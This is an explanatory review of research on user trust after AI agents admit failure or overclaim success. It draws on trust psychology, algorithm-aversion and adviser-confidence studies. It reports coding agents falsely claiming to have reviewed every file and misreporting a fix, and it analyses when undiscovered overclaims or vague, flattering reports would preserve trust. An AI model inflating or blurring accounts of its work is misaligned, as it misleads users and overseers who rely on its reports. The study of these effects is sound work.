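# User trust after AI systems admit failure or overclaim success

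## Failure reports, success claims and how trust in them is measured

AI systems that carry out tasks for people, such as writing software or searching documents, usually finish with a short report of what they did. When a task has gone wrong, the system can report the failure or present the task as done. To understand how such reports affect users, researchers have drawn on the psychology of trust between people, studies of pilots and plant operators who supervise automatic equipment, experiments with robots, and lately work on assistants that run on large language models, the text-producing programs behind chatbots.

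A coding agent is a language-model program that reads files, runs commands and edits code on its own. Suppose a user asks one to review 40 files for security problems before a release, and it opens 25, finds two problems and stops. It could report, "I read 25 of the 40 files and found two problems. I did not open the 15 in the billing folder." The user then knows which files were skipped, and she can send the agent back, read them herself or delay the release. If the agent instead reports, "I read all 40 files and found two problems," she wrongly believes it read the other 15, and nothing in the report helps her notice the error. The agent could also say, "I reviewed the code for security problems and found two." This is true, but she will probably assume it covers all 40 files.

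Real agents produce all three kinds of report. Smyth, Mantilla-Ramos and colleagues (2026), in *Quantifying Overclaiming Propensity in Frontier LLM Agents*, gave twelve models file-review tasks and compared each final report with the log of files the agent had opened. One task asked whether a payments service of 221 files was ready for release. In one run, Anthropic's Claude Opus 5 opened 175 files and reported that it had read all 221, "not a sample". It missed a planted defect in one of the 46 unopened files. In another run, the same model opened 167 files and reported that it had read about 100 in full and only searched the rest for particular faults. OpenAI's GPT-5.6-terra opened 136 files and reported that it had "enumerated and compiled all 221 modules", which was accurate but did not mention that it had left 85 files unopened. In a little over half of the incomplete reviews, the agent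 explicitly and falsely claimed a full review.

Smyth and colleagues check the report against the log without assessing intent. Likewise, "overclaim" here means a report that overstates how much was done or how well, whatever the cause.

### Four outcomes

A task can end in four ways for the user. In a true success report, the system correctly reports that it did the work. In an admitted failure, it reports, unprompted or before the user finds out, that it did not do the task or did it wrongly. In the other two cases, the system overclaims success, and the user either goes on believing the claim or later discovers that it was false.

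*Characterizing and Detecting Unfaithful Work Reports by Coding Agents* (Yang, He and colleagues, 2026) collects discovered overclaims from real programming sessions. In one session, a user complained that tables were missing from a database. The agent added some set-up calls and reported that the tables would now exist in time, but the user restarted the server and saw the same errors. The agent re-examined its routine only after the user objected. The routine was discarding every database command because each one began with a comment. The agent eventually acknowledged the failure, but this does not count as an admitted failure because the user had noticed it first.

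Undiscovered overclaims leave no such trace. At the moment of reporting, they look to the user exactly like true successes, and she will rate them accordingly. This complicates any comparison between a system that admits failure and one that does not. Let S be the average trust of users who believe a success report, A their trust after an admitted failure, and D their trust after a discovered overclaim. If users discover a share d of false claims, average trust after an overclaim is (1 − d) × S + d × D. As long as S is higher than D, that average exceeds A whenever

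d < (S − A) / (S − D).

Suppose that on a seven-point scale S is 6, A is 4.5 and D is 2.5. The threshold is then 1.5 / 3.5, or about 43%. If users catch fewer false claims than that, overclaiming leaves them more trusting on average than admitting would, even though each discovery does more damage than an admission. An experimenter who reveals every false claim to participants has set d to 1, and one who collects ratings straight after the report, with no later check, has set it to 0. They could reach opposite verdicts on the same system without either having made a mistake. (The formula is crude. A user who catches one false report may begin to doubt all the earlier ones.)

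Another problem with records of ordinary use is that a report's wording and the quality of the work behind it vary separately. In the tests by Smyth and colleagues, reviews that admitted a gap missed an even larger share of the planted defects than reviews that falsely claimed to be complete. Simply comparing users' ratings after the two kinds of report would mix reactions to the wording with reactions to the work.

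### Satisfaction, trust, reliance and calibration

Satisfaction is how good the user says an interaction was, usually in a rating given right afterward. Researchers can also infer it from what users write. Yang and colleagues used a language model to label the emotion in 849 messages that users wrote while dealing with false claims they had caught. The model labeled 40% of them as dissatisfied, compared with 18% of messages from other sessions. Some of that annoyance must come from the broken software, and the comparison sessions were randomly selected, so researchers can't tell from the gap whether a prompt admission would have annoyed people less.

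Trust is harder to define. *An Integrative Model of Organizational Trust* (Mayer, Davis and Schoorman, 1995) defines it as a willingness to be vulnerable to another party's actions, whether or not one can monitor that party. *Trust in automation* (Lee and See, 2004), a review of how people come to depend on automatic equipment, calls it an attitude, the expectation that an agent will help achieve one's goals when the outcome is uncertain and one has something to lose. Both definitions are close to a willingness to depend on a system under risk. The risk is essential because a user who is going to reread all 40 files anyway risks almost nothing by accepting the agent's report, so her acceptance is weak evidence of trust.

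Reliance is the behavior of accepting a system's output, or handing it a task, without checking. Lee and See treat trust as one of several influences on reliance, along with workload, time pressure and the user's confidence in her own skill. A user with a deadline in an hour may ship code based on a system's report that she doubts.

Most studies measure trust by questionnaire, and respondents may not draw the distinctions that the questionnaire assumes. In *Exploring Trust Calibration in XAI*, Ventura, Katzke and colleagues (2026) showed 418 people in the UK a program's classifications of skin lesions, with 15 cases per person. Participants rated their trust in each prediction, its trustworthiness and its likely accuracy, and had difficulty telling the three apart. If a trust score falls after a system admits failure, the change may therefore reflect little more than a lower estimate of the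 system's accuracy.

Calibration is how closely a user's trust in a system, or reliance on it, matches the system's reliability. A mean trust score of 5 out of 7 can be judged too high or too low only by comparing it with an error rate, which requires knowing which outputs were right. Benk and Sokol (2026), in *Trust Hinders Bidirectional Human-AI Alignment*, object that for many real decisions nobody knows this. In the example of the 40 files, a log at least shows which ones the agent opened.

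Where the right answers are known, two conditional rates describe the user's errors:

- over-reliance = wrong outputs the user accepts / all wrong outputs
- under-reliance = right outputs the user rejects / all right outputs

The acceptance rate alone does not measure over-reliance or under-reliance. A user who accepts every answer from a system that is right 95 times in 100 will rarely accept a wrong one, but her over-reliance is 100% because she accepts every wrong answer the system gives.

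These measures need not change together. In an invented example, two versions of an assistant each get 70 of 100 tasks right. The first reports success on all 100. The second admits 20 of its 30 failures and reports success on the other 80 tasks, including the 10 remaining failures. Users of the first version accept 90% of its success reports, while users of the second accept 80% because seeing it fail has made them warier. Neither group can tell true success reports from false ones.

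| | Always reports success | Admits 20 of 30 failures |
|---|---|---|
| Satisfaction (1 to 7) | 6.1 | 4.8 |
| Trust (tasks in 100 the user expects to be right) | 90 | 65 |
| Distance from the true figure of 70 | 20 | 5 |
| Outputs accepted unchecked | 90 | 64 |
| Over-reliance | 27 of 30 (90%) | 8 of 30 (27%) |
| Under-reliance | 7 of 70 (10%) | 14 of 70 (20%) |

Satisfaction, trust and total reliance all fall with the second version, and under-reliance doubles. But calibration improves, and users make the right decision on 78 tasks, up from 66. A researcher who had only the satisfaction ratings would recommend the first version, which never admits failure.

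Lee and See add that trust can be more or less specific. A user may trust a whole system to one degree or trust its functions to different degrees. An admission that names the 15 unread files lets her trust the review of the other 25 without lowering her trust in the whole agent.

### Ability, benevolence and integrity

Mayer and colleagues traced trust to three qualities that one person perceives in another. Ability is skill within a particular domain. Benevolence is goodwill toward the trusting person that isn't motivated by profit. Integrity is adherence to principles that the trusting person finds acceptable, and one sign of it is that someone's actions match their words.

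Suppose the user learns about the 15 unread files. If the agent lost track of a folder, she has found a limit to its ability. If the vendor set it to stop early to save computing costs, she may doubt its benevolence, meaning whether it serves her interests. And if the agent reported reading all 40, its words did not match its actions. Researchers call a breach of trust a competence violation when people attribute it to lack of skill or knowledge, and an integrity violation when they attribute it to dishonesty or disregard for accepted principles.

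Lee and See gave each quality a counterpart for machines. Ability becomes performance, which is what the automation does and how reliably. Integrity becomes process, which is how the automation works and whether its algorithms suit the situation. Benevolence becomes purpose, which is why the designers built it and whether people use it as they intended. Under this scheme the false "all 40" is a fault of process, since whatever produces the report does not keep track of which files the agent opened. But process doesn't capture all of integrity, because an operator can judge an algorithm unsuitable without feeling that anyone has lied to her.

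Scholars disagree about whether "integrity" applies to machines. Mayer and colleagues restricted their definition of trust to parties whom the truster perceives as acting "with volition". *Limits of trust in medical AI* (2025) is stricter, drawing on two theorists of trust between people. Annette Baier holds that trusting someone means relying on that person's good will, and Russell Hardin that it requires believing the other person's interests include one's own. If they are right, people can rely on a program but cannot trust it, and it has no integrity to violate. *Data over dialogue* (2025), which defends the same position, reports a reply by Georg Starke and co-authors that medical AI systems do exhibit a form of agency, because they actively influence the people and institutions around them. It also rejects the argument that machines can be trusted because people talk of trusting them,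 since everyday speech can be imprecise, as when people say "jealousy" but mean envy.

Another response is to look for integrity in the people behind the system. *Beyond Abstract Compliance* (2026) makes trust in AI conditional on the integrity of those who design, deploy and govern it. *The Ethics of Advanced AI Assistants* (2024) uses "trust" to cover trust in both the technology and the organisation that develops it. Lee and See had already suggested that automation embodies its designers' intentions rather than having its own, and that people may read intentions into it as it takes on human traits such as speech. According to *Honesty and Its Limits* (2026), honesty presupposes trust and not mere reliance, so a developer who argues that a system is safe because it is only a tool cannot also argue that it is safe because it is honest.

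Whether a machine can act in bad faith matters less for measuring trust than it may seem. In the model of Mayer and colleagues, integrity is something the truster perceives, so a questionnaire can record that users see bad faith in a machine even if the machine is incapable of it. In *Trust Violations due to Error or Choice*, Kox, Hennekens and colleagues (2025) acknowledged the objection but still used the terms ability, benevolence and integrity for robots, arguing that robots increasingly make their own decisions. Experiments can test how far users see bad faith in a false report.

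### Trust repair

Trust repair is anything a person or system says or does to restore trust after a breach. *A Literature Review of Trust Repair in HRI* (Esterwood and Robert, 2022) describes four common forms in human-robot interaction. The agent could use any of them after the user discovers that it never opened the billing folder.

- An apology expresses remorse and accepts blame: "I'm sorry I told you I had read every file."
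- An explanation gives the reason: "My file search skipped the billing folder, so I never saw those 15 files."
- A denial rejects blame and points to an outside cause: "I did read them, so the log must be incomplete."
- A promise concerns future conduct: "From now on I will list every file I have not opened."

Esterwood and Robert reviewed 22 robot studies and found mixed results for apologies, denials, explanations and promises as ways to repair trust. Admitting a failure differs from these repairs because it happens before the user discovers the failure, though the admission may well include an apology, an explanation or a promise. If a system has wrongly claimed success, falsely denying the failure afterwards is a second overclaim.

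### Three views

One view is that admitting failure protects trust, because people forgive a lack of skill more readily than a false report. Another is that it lowers trust and satisfaction, because it draws attention to failures that users might never have noticed. A third is that users' trust depends more on how well the AI performs than on what it says, and that the phrasing of a report changes their trust only slightly or briefly.

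Much of this disagreement is about facts. If users see a machine's false report as just another malfunction, the protective view loses its main support, and it is weaker still if they rarely discover that a success claim was false. The view that admissions are harmful depends on what counts as harm, since lower trust doesn't hurt a user who had trusted the system too much. It therefore matters whether admissions help users avoid incorrect outputs or only make them warier of everything, and how much more useful a success report is when the system also reports its failures. The content of the admission may matter too, since "something went wrong" gives users far less to act on than a list of the 15 affected files. Most of these reactions could also be different after a month of daily use than at the end of a single session.

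## The case that admitting failure protects trust

Supporters of this view can grant that admitting a failure lowers a user's trust, but they hold that trust falls further if the system hides the failure and the user finds out.

1. An admitted failure is evidence about competence, and people discount a single bad result when they judge competence.
2. A discovered overclaim is evidence about honesty, and people treat a single dishonest act as telling when they judge honesty.
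3. A user who discovers an overclaim learns of the failed task as well. She has every doubt about competence that an admission would have given her, plus new doubts about honesty.
4. So the same failed task costs more trust when the system hid it and the user found out.

In the 40-file example, a user who catches the false "all 40" claim also has reason to doubt what the agent told her about last week's work. The argument applies only to overclaims that users discover.

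### Why one lie outweighs one mistake

The idea that people weigh mistakes and lies differently comes from psychologists Reeder and Brewer's 1979 model of how we infer character from behavior. Kim, Ferrin and colleagues (2004) applied it to trust in *Removing the Shadow of Suspicion*. According to the model, people assume that, for some traits, being at one end of the scale limits what a person is able or willing to do, while being at the other end does not.

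With competence, the unskilled are restricted in what they can do. A skilled accountant can prepare a tax return well or badly, depending on her effort and the circumstances, but an unskilled one can only do it badly. A good return is therefore strong evidence of skill, while a bad return is weak evidence of a lack of skill, because either accountant could have prepared it.

People expect an honest person to act honestly in every situation, but they expect a dishonest person to act honestly or dishonestly depending on the incentives and the chance of being caught. An honest act is therefore weak evidence of a person's character, while a dishonest act is strong evidence. Kim and colleagues compare a baseball player with an employee who steals. One home run makes the player a home run hitter even if he strikes out afterward, but one theft from the company makes the employee an embezzler however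 many honest years follow.

Bayes' rule, the standard formula for revising a belief on new evidence, shows what this implies for recovery:

new odds = old odds × P(act, if the system has the trait) / P(act, if it lacks it)

Suppose a user is 80% sure that a system is skilled and 80% sure that it is honest. (All figures here are invented.) She thinks a skilled system fails 25% of its tasks and an unskilled one 90%. One failure lowers her confidence in its skill to 53%, but a success on the next task raises it to 89%, above where it began. She also thinks an honest system gives a false report 1% of the time and a dishonest one 25% of the time. One false report lowers her confidence in its honesty to 14%, and a true report after that raises it only to 17%. She would need 12 true reports in a row after the false one to be 80% sure again.

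The result depends heavily on her assumption that an honest system misreports one time in 100. If she assumed one time in 10, the false report would leave her 62% sure that the system was honest. People may be this lenient with machines, but the experiments described here can't show whether they are, because participants judged only other people or partners they believed to be people.

### The applicant who filed a bad tax return

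Kim and colleagues asked 200 business students to act as managers hiring a senior tax accountant. Each student watched a video of a job interview in which the recruiter tells the applicant that references from her former employer said she filed a return that understated a client's capital gains. In half the videos the references blame her poor knowledge of the tax code, an accusation of incompetence, and in the other half they say she did it on purpose. The applicant then either apologizes, taking responsibility and saying it won't happen again, or denies the accusation and blames office politics.

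Students rated a job candidate's integrity higher after an apology than after a denial when she was accused of incompetence (5.32 against 4.27 out of 7), but lower when she was accused of deliberate fraud (2.73 against 4.39). Their willingness to hire her followed the same pattern, though the advantage of apologizing for incompetence was small (4.56 against 4.22).

Nobody in that study learned whether the accusation was true, so the denials might have been honest. In a second study, 444 students watched the video and then read a memo reporting that the state accountancy board had investigated and found the applicant either innocent or guilty. These are the mean ratings on seven-point scales when the board found her guilty.

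| | Apologized for a mistake | Denied a mistake | Apologized for fraud | Denied fraud |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Perceived integrity | 4.60 | 2.62 | 2.63 | 2.72 |
| Perceived competence | 4.30 | 4.10 | 5.78 | 5.11 |
| Willingness to hire | 4.21 | 2.85 | 4.07 | 2.82 |
| Willingness to take a risk on her | 3.19 | 2.63 | 2.90 | 3.05 |
| Responsibility given if hired | 2.97 | 2.82 | 3.15 | 2.98 |

When the applicant had made a mistake, the tax return and the board's ruling were the same whether she had apologized or denied it, so the difference in ratings comes from what she said. The false denial lowered her perceived integrity to the level of an applicant who had committed fraud, but hardly changed her perceived competence. This is consistent with the argument that hiding a failure makes people doubt someone's honesty without much changing their existing doubts about her competence.

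Across the whole study, an apology did better than a denial when the board found her guilty, and a denial did better when it found her innocent. Her integrity was rated 3.39 when she apologized for a fraud she hadn't committed, against 5.30 when she truthfully denied it. An account therefore helped when later evidence supported it, and an apology alone did not guarantee that.

The study does not directly compare admitted failures with discovered overclaims. The applicant spoke only after the recruiter had confronted her, so her apology was not an admission made before anyone found out. Her denial was also a response to an accusation, whereas an AI system that overclaims reports success unprompted. The board's memo used the word "malfeasance" whichever accusation she faced, which may have led some students to read a denied mistake as fraud. The bottom row of the table is also a reason for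 caution, because students asked to imagine that they had already hired her gave the applicant who had lied about her mistake almost as much responsibility as the one who had apologized. The lie affected the decision to hire her much more than how much work to give her afterward.

### Separating the bad act from the lie

An apology and a denial differ in several respects, including what each implies about future conduct. In *Promises and lies*, Schweitzer, Hershey and Bradlow (2006) isolated the effect of lying with a game that 262 people, nearly all aged 19 to 22, played for real money over seven rounds. In each round, participants could keep $6 or pass it to a partner. If they passed it, the money tripled to $18 and the partner decided how much to return. They could also split the $6 evenly, but few did. Passing paid off only if the partner returned a fair share, so the researchers used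 it to measure trust. Passing closely tracked the trust ratings that participants gave after each round.

The partner was fictitious, and for every participant the experimenters had it return nothing in rounds 1 and 2 and $9 in each round from 3 to 7. Participants learned of these choices even in rounds where they had kept their money. Half of them received handwritten notes from the partner before rounds 1 and 2 promising to return $12. The other half received a sheet on which the partner had ticked a box declining to send a message. Before round 3, participants in each half received an apology, a promise to return $9 in every round, both, or neither.

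Both halves saw the same bad act, but only one received a false note about it. If they behave differently in later rounds, the false notes must be the cause.

Schweitzer and colleagues report average earnings for each group, from which readers can calculate how often participants passed the money. The last column gives their statistical model's estimate of how often participants would eventually pass it if the fair returns continued indefinitely.

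| Notes before rounds 1 and 2 | Note before round 3 | Passed, rounds 1–2 | Passed, rounds 3–6 | Long-run estimate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | None | 45% | 57% | 89% |
| None | Promise | 50% | 86% | 90% |
| None | Apology | 32% | 62% | 92% |
| None | Both | 58% | 79% | 86% |
| False | None | 71% | 36% | 52% |
| False | Promise | 65% | 47% | 60% |
| False | Apology | 62% | 39% | 58% |
| False | Both | 69% | 50% | 73% |

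The false notes worked at first, since participants who received them passed more often in the opening rounds. Among participants who got no note before round 3, the modelled rate of passing in that round was the same with and without the earlier lies. Those who had been lied to passed less often only once the partner began to behave well, and the gap grew from 15 percentage points in round 4 to 30 in round 5 and 36 in round 6. Participants who had only seen the partner keep the money regained trust as the fair returns continued, but many of those who had also received false notes did not. Measuring trust only once, straight after the second betrayal, would not have revealed this harm.

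A promise raised passing quickly when no lie had come before it, by 58 points in round 3, 35 in round 4 and 15 in round 5. After that, fair returns alone had raised passing just as much. Following the false notes, when participants had little reason to believe another promise from that partner, the same promise added only about 7 points in round 3.

The apology alone did not reliably affect trust recovery, whether or not the partner had lied earlier. This is only limited evidence against the idea that admitting failure protects trust, because participants had already seen the partner keep the money and so learned nothing new from the apology about what had happened. The partner also confessed to greed in the apology ("I tried taking so much"), and on Reeder and Brewer's model, confessing to bad character shouldn't help.

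After the last round, participants rated the partner's trustworthiness, integrity, honesty and reliability. Among those who had received no note before round 3, the average rating was 3.48 out of 7 without the earlier lies and 2.21 with them, after five fair returns in a row. Averaged over all the groups, a real partner who lied would have earned about $7 more over the first two rounds than one who sent no note, but about $10 less over the next four.

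The size of these effects is uncertain. The four groups without false notes were all treated identically in rounds 1 and 2, yet their passing rates ranged from 32% to 58%. With only 30 to 39 people in a group, chance can change the rates a good deal. The long-run column extends a curve fitted to a few rounds, so Schweitzer and colleagues' conclusion that trust "never fully recovers" after deception goes beyond what they observed. The false notes also led more people to pass money in the opening rounds, so more of them had their money taken. Those losses may explain part of the gap, although people who passed early also tended to pass more later, which would tend to narrow it.

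The game also made recovery easier than it often is in ordinary life, because participants who had stopped passing money still saw each fair return. A user who stops giving work to an agent doesn't see the work it would have done well.

The lies in the game were promises about the future, whereas an overclaim is a false account of the past. Schweitzer gave an example closer to an overclaim in Knowledge at Wharton, the magazine of the business school where the three researchers worked. You lend a friend a DVD, and he agrees to mail it back to the rental company. In one version he forgets. In the other he tells you he has sent it, and you then see it on top of his television. The second friend has overclaimed in the sense used here. The experiment compared a lie with silence, and it did not include anyone like him or a partner who owned up before the participant found out.

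### How far the premises hold

An accusation of incompetence does a lot of harm, which suggests that people don't simply discount a single mistake. In a pilot study, Kim and colleagues had 71 other students rate the applicant just before and just after the recruiter's accusation, without showing them her reply. The accusation of ignorance lowered her perceived competence from 5.64 to 2.68, and the accusation of fraud lowered her perceived integrity by almost exactly as much, from 5.11 to 2.14. Willingness to hire fell further after the fraud accusation, by 2.84 points against 2.02. But in a similar pilot with 36 students, reported in *Silence Speaks Volumes*, Ferrin, Kim and colleagues (2007) found that the two drops in willingness to hire were nearly equal (1.60 and 1.48).

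The asymmetry appears after the applicant confesses. In the main study of 200 students, an applicant who admitted to not knowing the tax code was rated 4.56 for competence, well above the 2.68 that the pilot group gave right after the accusation. One who admitted to fraud was rated 2.73 for integrity, only slightly above the pilot's 2.14. The comparison is rough because it uses different groups of students, but it suggests rewording the premise to say that one failure hurts at once, and people are then willing to treat it as an exception. They may not do the same for an agent that admits a failure every day, because failures that frequent are hard to see as exceptions.

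The premise that people treat one dishonest act as telling is better supported, though it depends on who is judging. *Perceptions of High Integrity Can Persist After Deception* (Haselhuhn, Schweitzer, Kray and colleagues, 2017) studied people who learned after a negotiation that the other side had deceived them. Those who believed that negotiating ability can change lowered their opinion of the deceiver's integrity. Those who believed that such abilities are fixed kept their first impression and did not see the deception as an ethical violation. Negotiators often expect some bluffing, so this may be an unusually forgiving setting, but the study does show that some people's trust can survive the discovery of a lie.

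Beliefs about whether people can change also affect recovery, though here they seem to have the opposite effect. Haselhuhn, Schweitzer and Wood (2010), in *How Implicit Beliefs Influence Trust Recovery*, found that people who think moral character can change are more willing to trust again after an apology and some good behavior. According to the Association for Psychological Science's general-audience article *I'm sorry, I've changed, I promise*, volunteers first read an essay arguing either that people can become more ethical or that they cannot. They then played a version of the $6 game in which the partner kept the money in early rounds, apologized and promised to do better. Volunteers who had read that people cannot become more ethical were much less likely to trust the partner again.

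The two findings are consistent if a belief in fixed traits makes people hold on to their first conclusion. In the negotiation, people formed a good first impression before the lie came to light, whereas the partner in the game began by keeping the money. If this explanation is right, a discovered overclaim would do the most damage early on, before a user has formed a good opinion of the system. However, the game tested recovery from a betrayal, and the partner sent no false messages.

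### Silence and late confession

A system that has failed can also say nothing about it. Ferrin and colleagues tested a human version, in which the accused person declines to confirm or deny the accusation. In their first study, 102 graduate students watched the job interview with a third reply added: the applicant said the matter was complex and should stay between her and her former firm. In their second, 241 students in Singapore read about a chief executive who had asked his staff to take a pay cut and pledged to give up a stock payout himself, but reportedly received the payout anyway. The report attributed this either to his not knowing the terms of his own pay or to deceit.

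When the accusation concerned incompetence, silence did worse than an apology. Perceived integrity was 4.17 after silence and 4.98 after an apology in the interview, and 3.60 and 4.70 for the executive. Silence did no better than denial in either case. Students were also less willing to take a risk on the executive after silence (3.03) than after an apology (3.70), although in the interview the difference in willingness to hire was too small to rule out chance. On this evidence, someone accused of a mistake does better to admit it than to refuse to comment.

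Ferrin and colleagues explain the weakness of silence with a theory of belief that the psychologist Daniel Gilbert and co-workers tested in the early 1990s. The theory holds that people accept a statement as they understand it, and reject it only afterward, if they have the time and motivation. Someone who hears an accusation therefore believes it at first, and a refusal to comment gives them no reason to stop. The theory gives less support to the case for admission when it is applied to an agent's report. The user first reads the agent's own claim, "I reviewed the code for security problems", and goes on believing that the review was complete unless something later prompts her to question it. An omission from a report is also harder to notice than an accused person's refusal to comment.

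The most serious objection to the argument is that an admission can damage trust when it follows a false claim. An agent that skips 15 of 40 files and lists them in its first report admits only to a limited review. If it instead claims to have read all 40 and corrects itself the next day, it also admits to a false report, and when the breach is one of honesty, the confession is proof of it. In the first study by Kim and colleagues, with no other evidence of guilt, an applicant who apologized for fraud scored 2.73 for integrity, against 4.39 for one who denied it. In the interview study by Ferrin and colleagues, the scores were 2.22 and 4.41, and even refusing to comment earned 3.57. An admission therefore protects trust most clearly when it comes before the false claim or in place of it.

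Independent proof of guilt weakens the case for denial. After the accountancy board found the applicant guilty of fraud, her perceived integrity was about the same whether she had denied the fraud or confessed to it (2.72 against 2.63), but willingness to hire her was more than a point lower if she had denied it (2.82 against 4.07). As far as trust is concerned, someone who has made a false claim has a reason to confess first only if they expect it to be exposed. Kim and colleagues worried that even guilty people had an incentive to deny fraud, because a false denial scored little worse than a confession on most of their measures. They suggested that managers may need to reward honesty deliberately.

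A late confession might also do less harm if it gives the false report an innocent cause, such as "My file search skipped a folder, so the count I gave you was wrong." In the interview videos, the tax return was the same in every version, but changing the stated cause was enough to make an apology the worse reply instead of the better one. A coding agent's innocent explanation may well be true, so it is unclear whether users would attribute its false report to bad faith in the first place.

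## The case that admitting failure costs trust and satisfaction

In the experiments by Kim and colleagues and by Schweitzer and colleagues, everyone learned of the bad act. Someone who thinks admitting failure reduces trust and satisfaction can accept those results but reply that users of AI systems are often in a different position, because they haven't checked the work and have no particular reason to doubt a report of success.

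The case rests on three claims. An admission alerts users to errors they would have missed. People who see a machine make mistakes tend to abandon it, even when it does better than they do. And people prefer confident advisers to hesitant ones.

The claim about missed errors needs little evidence. If a coding agent does the same incomplete work in two runs but admits the gap in only one, only that run gives the user a reason to think less of it at that moment. The size of this effect depends on how people react when they learn that a machine has made mistakes.

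### Watching a model make mistakes

Algorithm aversion is a reluctance to use an algorithm that outperforms the human alternative. *Algorithm Aversion* (Dietvorst, Simmons and Massey, 2015) reports five studies of it with 2,367 people in total. In the first, 361 people played admissions officers at a business school. They read past students' applications and predicted each student's percentile rank among classmates. A statistical model made the same predictions from the same data.

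One group made 15 practice predictions and saw the true result after each. A second group saw the model's predictions and the true results, a third made their own predictions and saw the model's as well as the true results, and a fourth skipped the practice. Everyone then chose whether their own predictions or the model's would determine their bonus for all of the next ten students. Each prediction within 5 percentiles of the truth earned them $1.

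The model's predictions would have earned participants $1.78 on average, compared with $1.38 for their own predictions. Yet people who had watched the model were less likely to choose it. Dietvorst and colleagues found the same in a second task, in which 1,036 people recruited online guessed how US states ranked by number of airline passengers. The model's guesses were off by about 4 ranks on average, compared with about 8 for the participants' guesses. These are the average confidence ratings in the two studies, on a five-point scale.

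| | No practice | Saw own errors | Saw model's errors | Saw both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Students: confidence in model | 3.04 | 3.17 | 2.49 | 2.63 |
| Students: confidence in self | 2.70 | 2.47 | 2.60 | 2.66 |
| Airlines: confidence in model | 3.75 | 3.61 | 3.34 | 3.36 |
| Airlines: confidence in self | 2.92 | 2.78 | 2.83 | 2.90 |

People's confidence in the model fell by about half a point after they saw its errors, while their confidence in themselves changed much less after they saw their own larger errors. Across the five studies, 83% of those who saw both sets of predictions saw the model do better. Even these people were less likely to bet on the model than people who had never seen it perform, although in one study the difference was small enough to be due to chance.

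The effect on choices could be modest. In the airline study, among participants who thought the model was more likely than they were to get a rank exactly right, 63% of those who hadn't seen it perform bet on it, compared with 55% of those who had.

Some of the loss of confidence was justified. Participants in the airline study who had no practice expected the model to rank about 30 of the 50 states exactly right, but it ranked only 6 correctly. Those who had watched it expected about 15, which was closer but still far too high. Their trust was better calibrated, but they made worse choices because they were choosing between the model and their own predictions, which were exactly right for only about 2 states.

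In these studies, the researchers revealed the model's errors, and the model never reported on its own work. The comparison is therefore between errors people know about and errors they don't. An admission also makes errors known, and it may do more harm than the researchers' feedback did, because participants saw the model's good predictions along with its bad ones, while a user who reads an admission sees mainly the failure. But participants couldn't know in advance which predictions would be wrong, so they had to accept or reject the model as a whole. A user who is told which files were skipped doesn't have to accept or reject all of the work.

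Follow-up work suggests that the all-or-nothing choice matters. *Overcoming Algorithm Aversion* (Dietvorst, Simmons and Massey, 2016) found in three further studies that people will use an imperfect algorithm if they can modify its forecasts, even slightly. Users of a coding agent can edit whatever it produces, so they may be more forgiving than people who had to stake a bonus on a fixed model. Participants in the original studies also thought that humans were better than the model at learning from mistakes, but users may not think the same about an agent that corrects its code when they point out a fault. The original effect also varied in strength. Dietvorst and colleagues ran the large airline study because some of their earlier, similar studies had given weaker results.

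### Confident and hesitant advisers

An agent that admits failure also gives up the chance to sound confident. In *Cheap talk and credibility*, Sah, Moore and MacCoun (2013) tested how much sounding confident helps an adviser. Participants estimated strangers' weights from head-and-shoulders photographs, then could revise each estimate after reading advice from a fictional adviser who had supposedly seen a full-body picture. The advice gave a ten-pound range and the adviser's confidence in it, which averaged 95% for confident advisers and 30% for hesitant ones. Some advisers were always right, while others were always wrong by 20 to 40 pounds.

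Sah and colleagues measured how far participants moved from their first estimate toward the advice. Participants also rated whether they trusted and liked the adviser, whether the adviser was competent, consistent and reliable, and whether they had taken the advice. The researchers averaged these six ratings into a credibility score.

In their second study, with 377 people, they varied what participants could learn about the adviser's accuracy. Some learned after every photograph how far off the adviser had been, some learned nothing, and others could buy the information. The table gives the average movement toward the advice, with right and wrong advisers combined.

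| Feedback on the adviser's accuracy | Confident adviser | Hesitant adviser |
|---|---|---|
| None | 93% | 60% |
| Available for a price | 77% | 54% |
| Free after every photograph | 72% | 63% |

Without feedback, participants could not tell good advice from bad, and they followed confident advisers much further than hesitant ones. They also rated the confident advisers as more credible (3.54 versus 3.20 on a five-point scale). With free feedback, the difference in how far they followed the advice was not statistically significant, and the adviser's past accuracy mattered far more. When feedback cost money, participants who didn't buy any still followed confident advisers further, moving 83% of the way toward a confident adviser and 42% toward a hesitant one. Participants who bought feedback moved 67% toward a confident adviser and 68% toward a hesitant one.

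Free feedback also reversed the credibility ratings of advisers who were wrong. Participants rated the confident ones 2.39 and the hesitant ones 2.98. Ratings were similar in the first study, which had 184 participants (2.23 and 2.84).

A hesitant adviser only roughly resembles a system that admits failure, because an adviser who reports 30% confidence is warning that the advice may be wrong, while the system is acknowledging that it is wrong. The confident adviser who is wrong every time more closely resembles a system that overclaims success.

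### When exposure removes the benefit of confidence

Witnesses can lose credibility by being confident about something they get wrong. Tenney, MacCoun and colleagues (2007), in *Calibration trumps confidence as a basis for witness credibility*, found in two experiments that an error damaged a witness's credibility more if the witness had been confident about it. The Psychologist, the magazine of the British Psychological Society, describes a comparison of two witnesses to a car accident. People at first found the confident witness more credible, but after learning that both had made a mistake about what they had been doing earlier that day, they found the unconfident one more credible. The error was unrelated to the accident, which suggests that people had changed how much weight they gave to the witness's confidence.

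MacCoun, Spellman and Tenney (2008) argue that people treat confidence as a sign of accuracy only when they lack better information. In their experiments, a witness's credibility depended on whether the witness's confidence matched their accuracy, rather than on either alone.

Kennedy, Anderson and Moore (2013) found in three studies that people who acted more confident than their ability justified gained status in the eyes of others. Even when given clear, objective information about how these people had really performed, observers did not give them lower status than people who had judged themselves accurately.

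In *Is Overconfidence a Social Liability?* (2019), Tenney, Meikle and colleagues noticed that the witnesses had stated their confidence in words, whereas the people in the status studies had mostly shown it through tone of voice and posture. In their experiments, participants compared a confident person with a cautious one, as possible collaborators or advisers, and then learned how well each had performed. Participants at first preferred the confident person, whether the confidence came through in words or manner. When the performance turned out to be poor, they thought worse of a person who had claimed confidence in words than of the cautious one, but they still thought better of a person who had only acted confident. A confident manner also hurt the person's reputation if it was clearly attached to a claim that could be proved false.

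Tenney and colleagues attribute the difference to plausible deniability. A loud voice doesn't commit the speaker to being 95% sure of anything in particular, so a later failure doesn't contradict it.

Exposure therefore reversed the credibility advantage of confidence when people received clear feedback and the confidence was attached to a specific claim. The advantage remained when confidence was expressed only through manner. If this carries over to machines, falsely reporting "I read all 40 files" is riskier because the user can disprove it by checking the log. "I reviewed the code for security problems and found two" can sound just as confident but gives the user nothing to disprove. An agent's developer concerned only with trust would have more reason to avoid precise false claims than vague, flattering ones. However, participants in all of these studies judged other people, and a written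 report has no posture or tone of voice.

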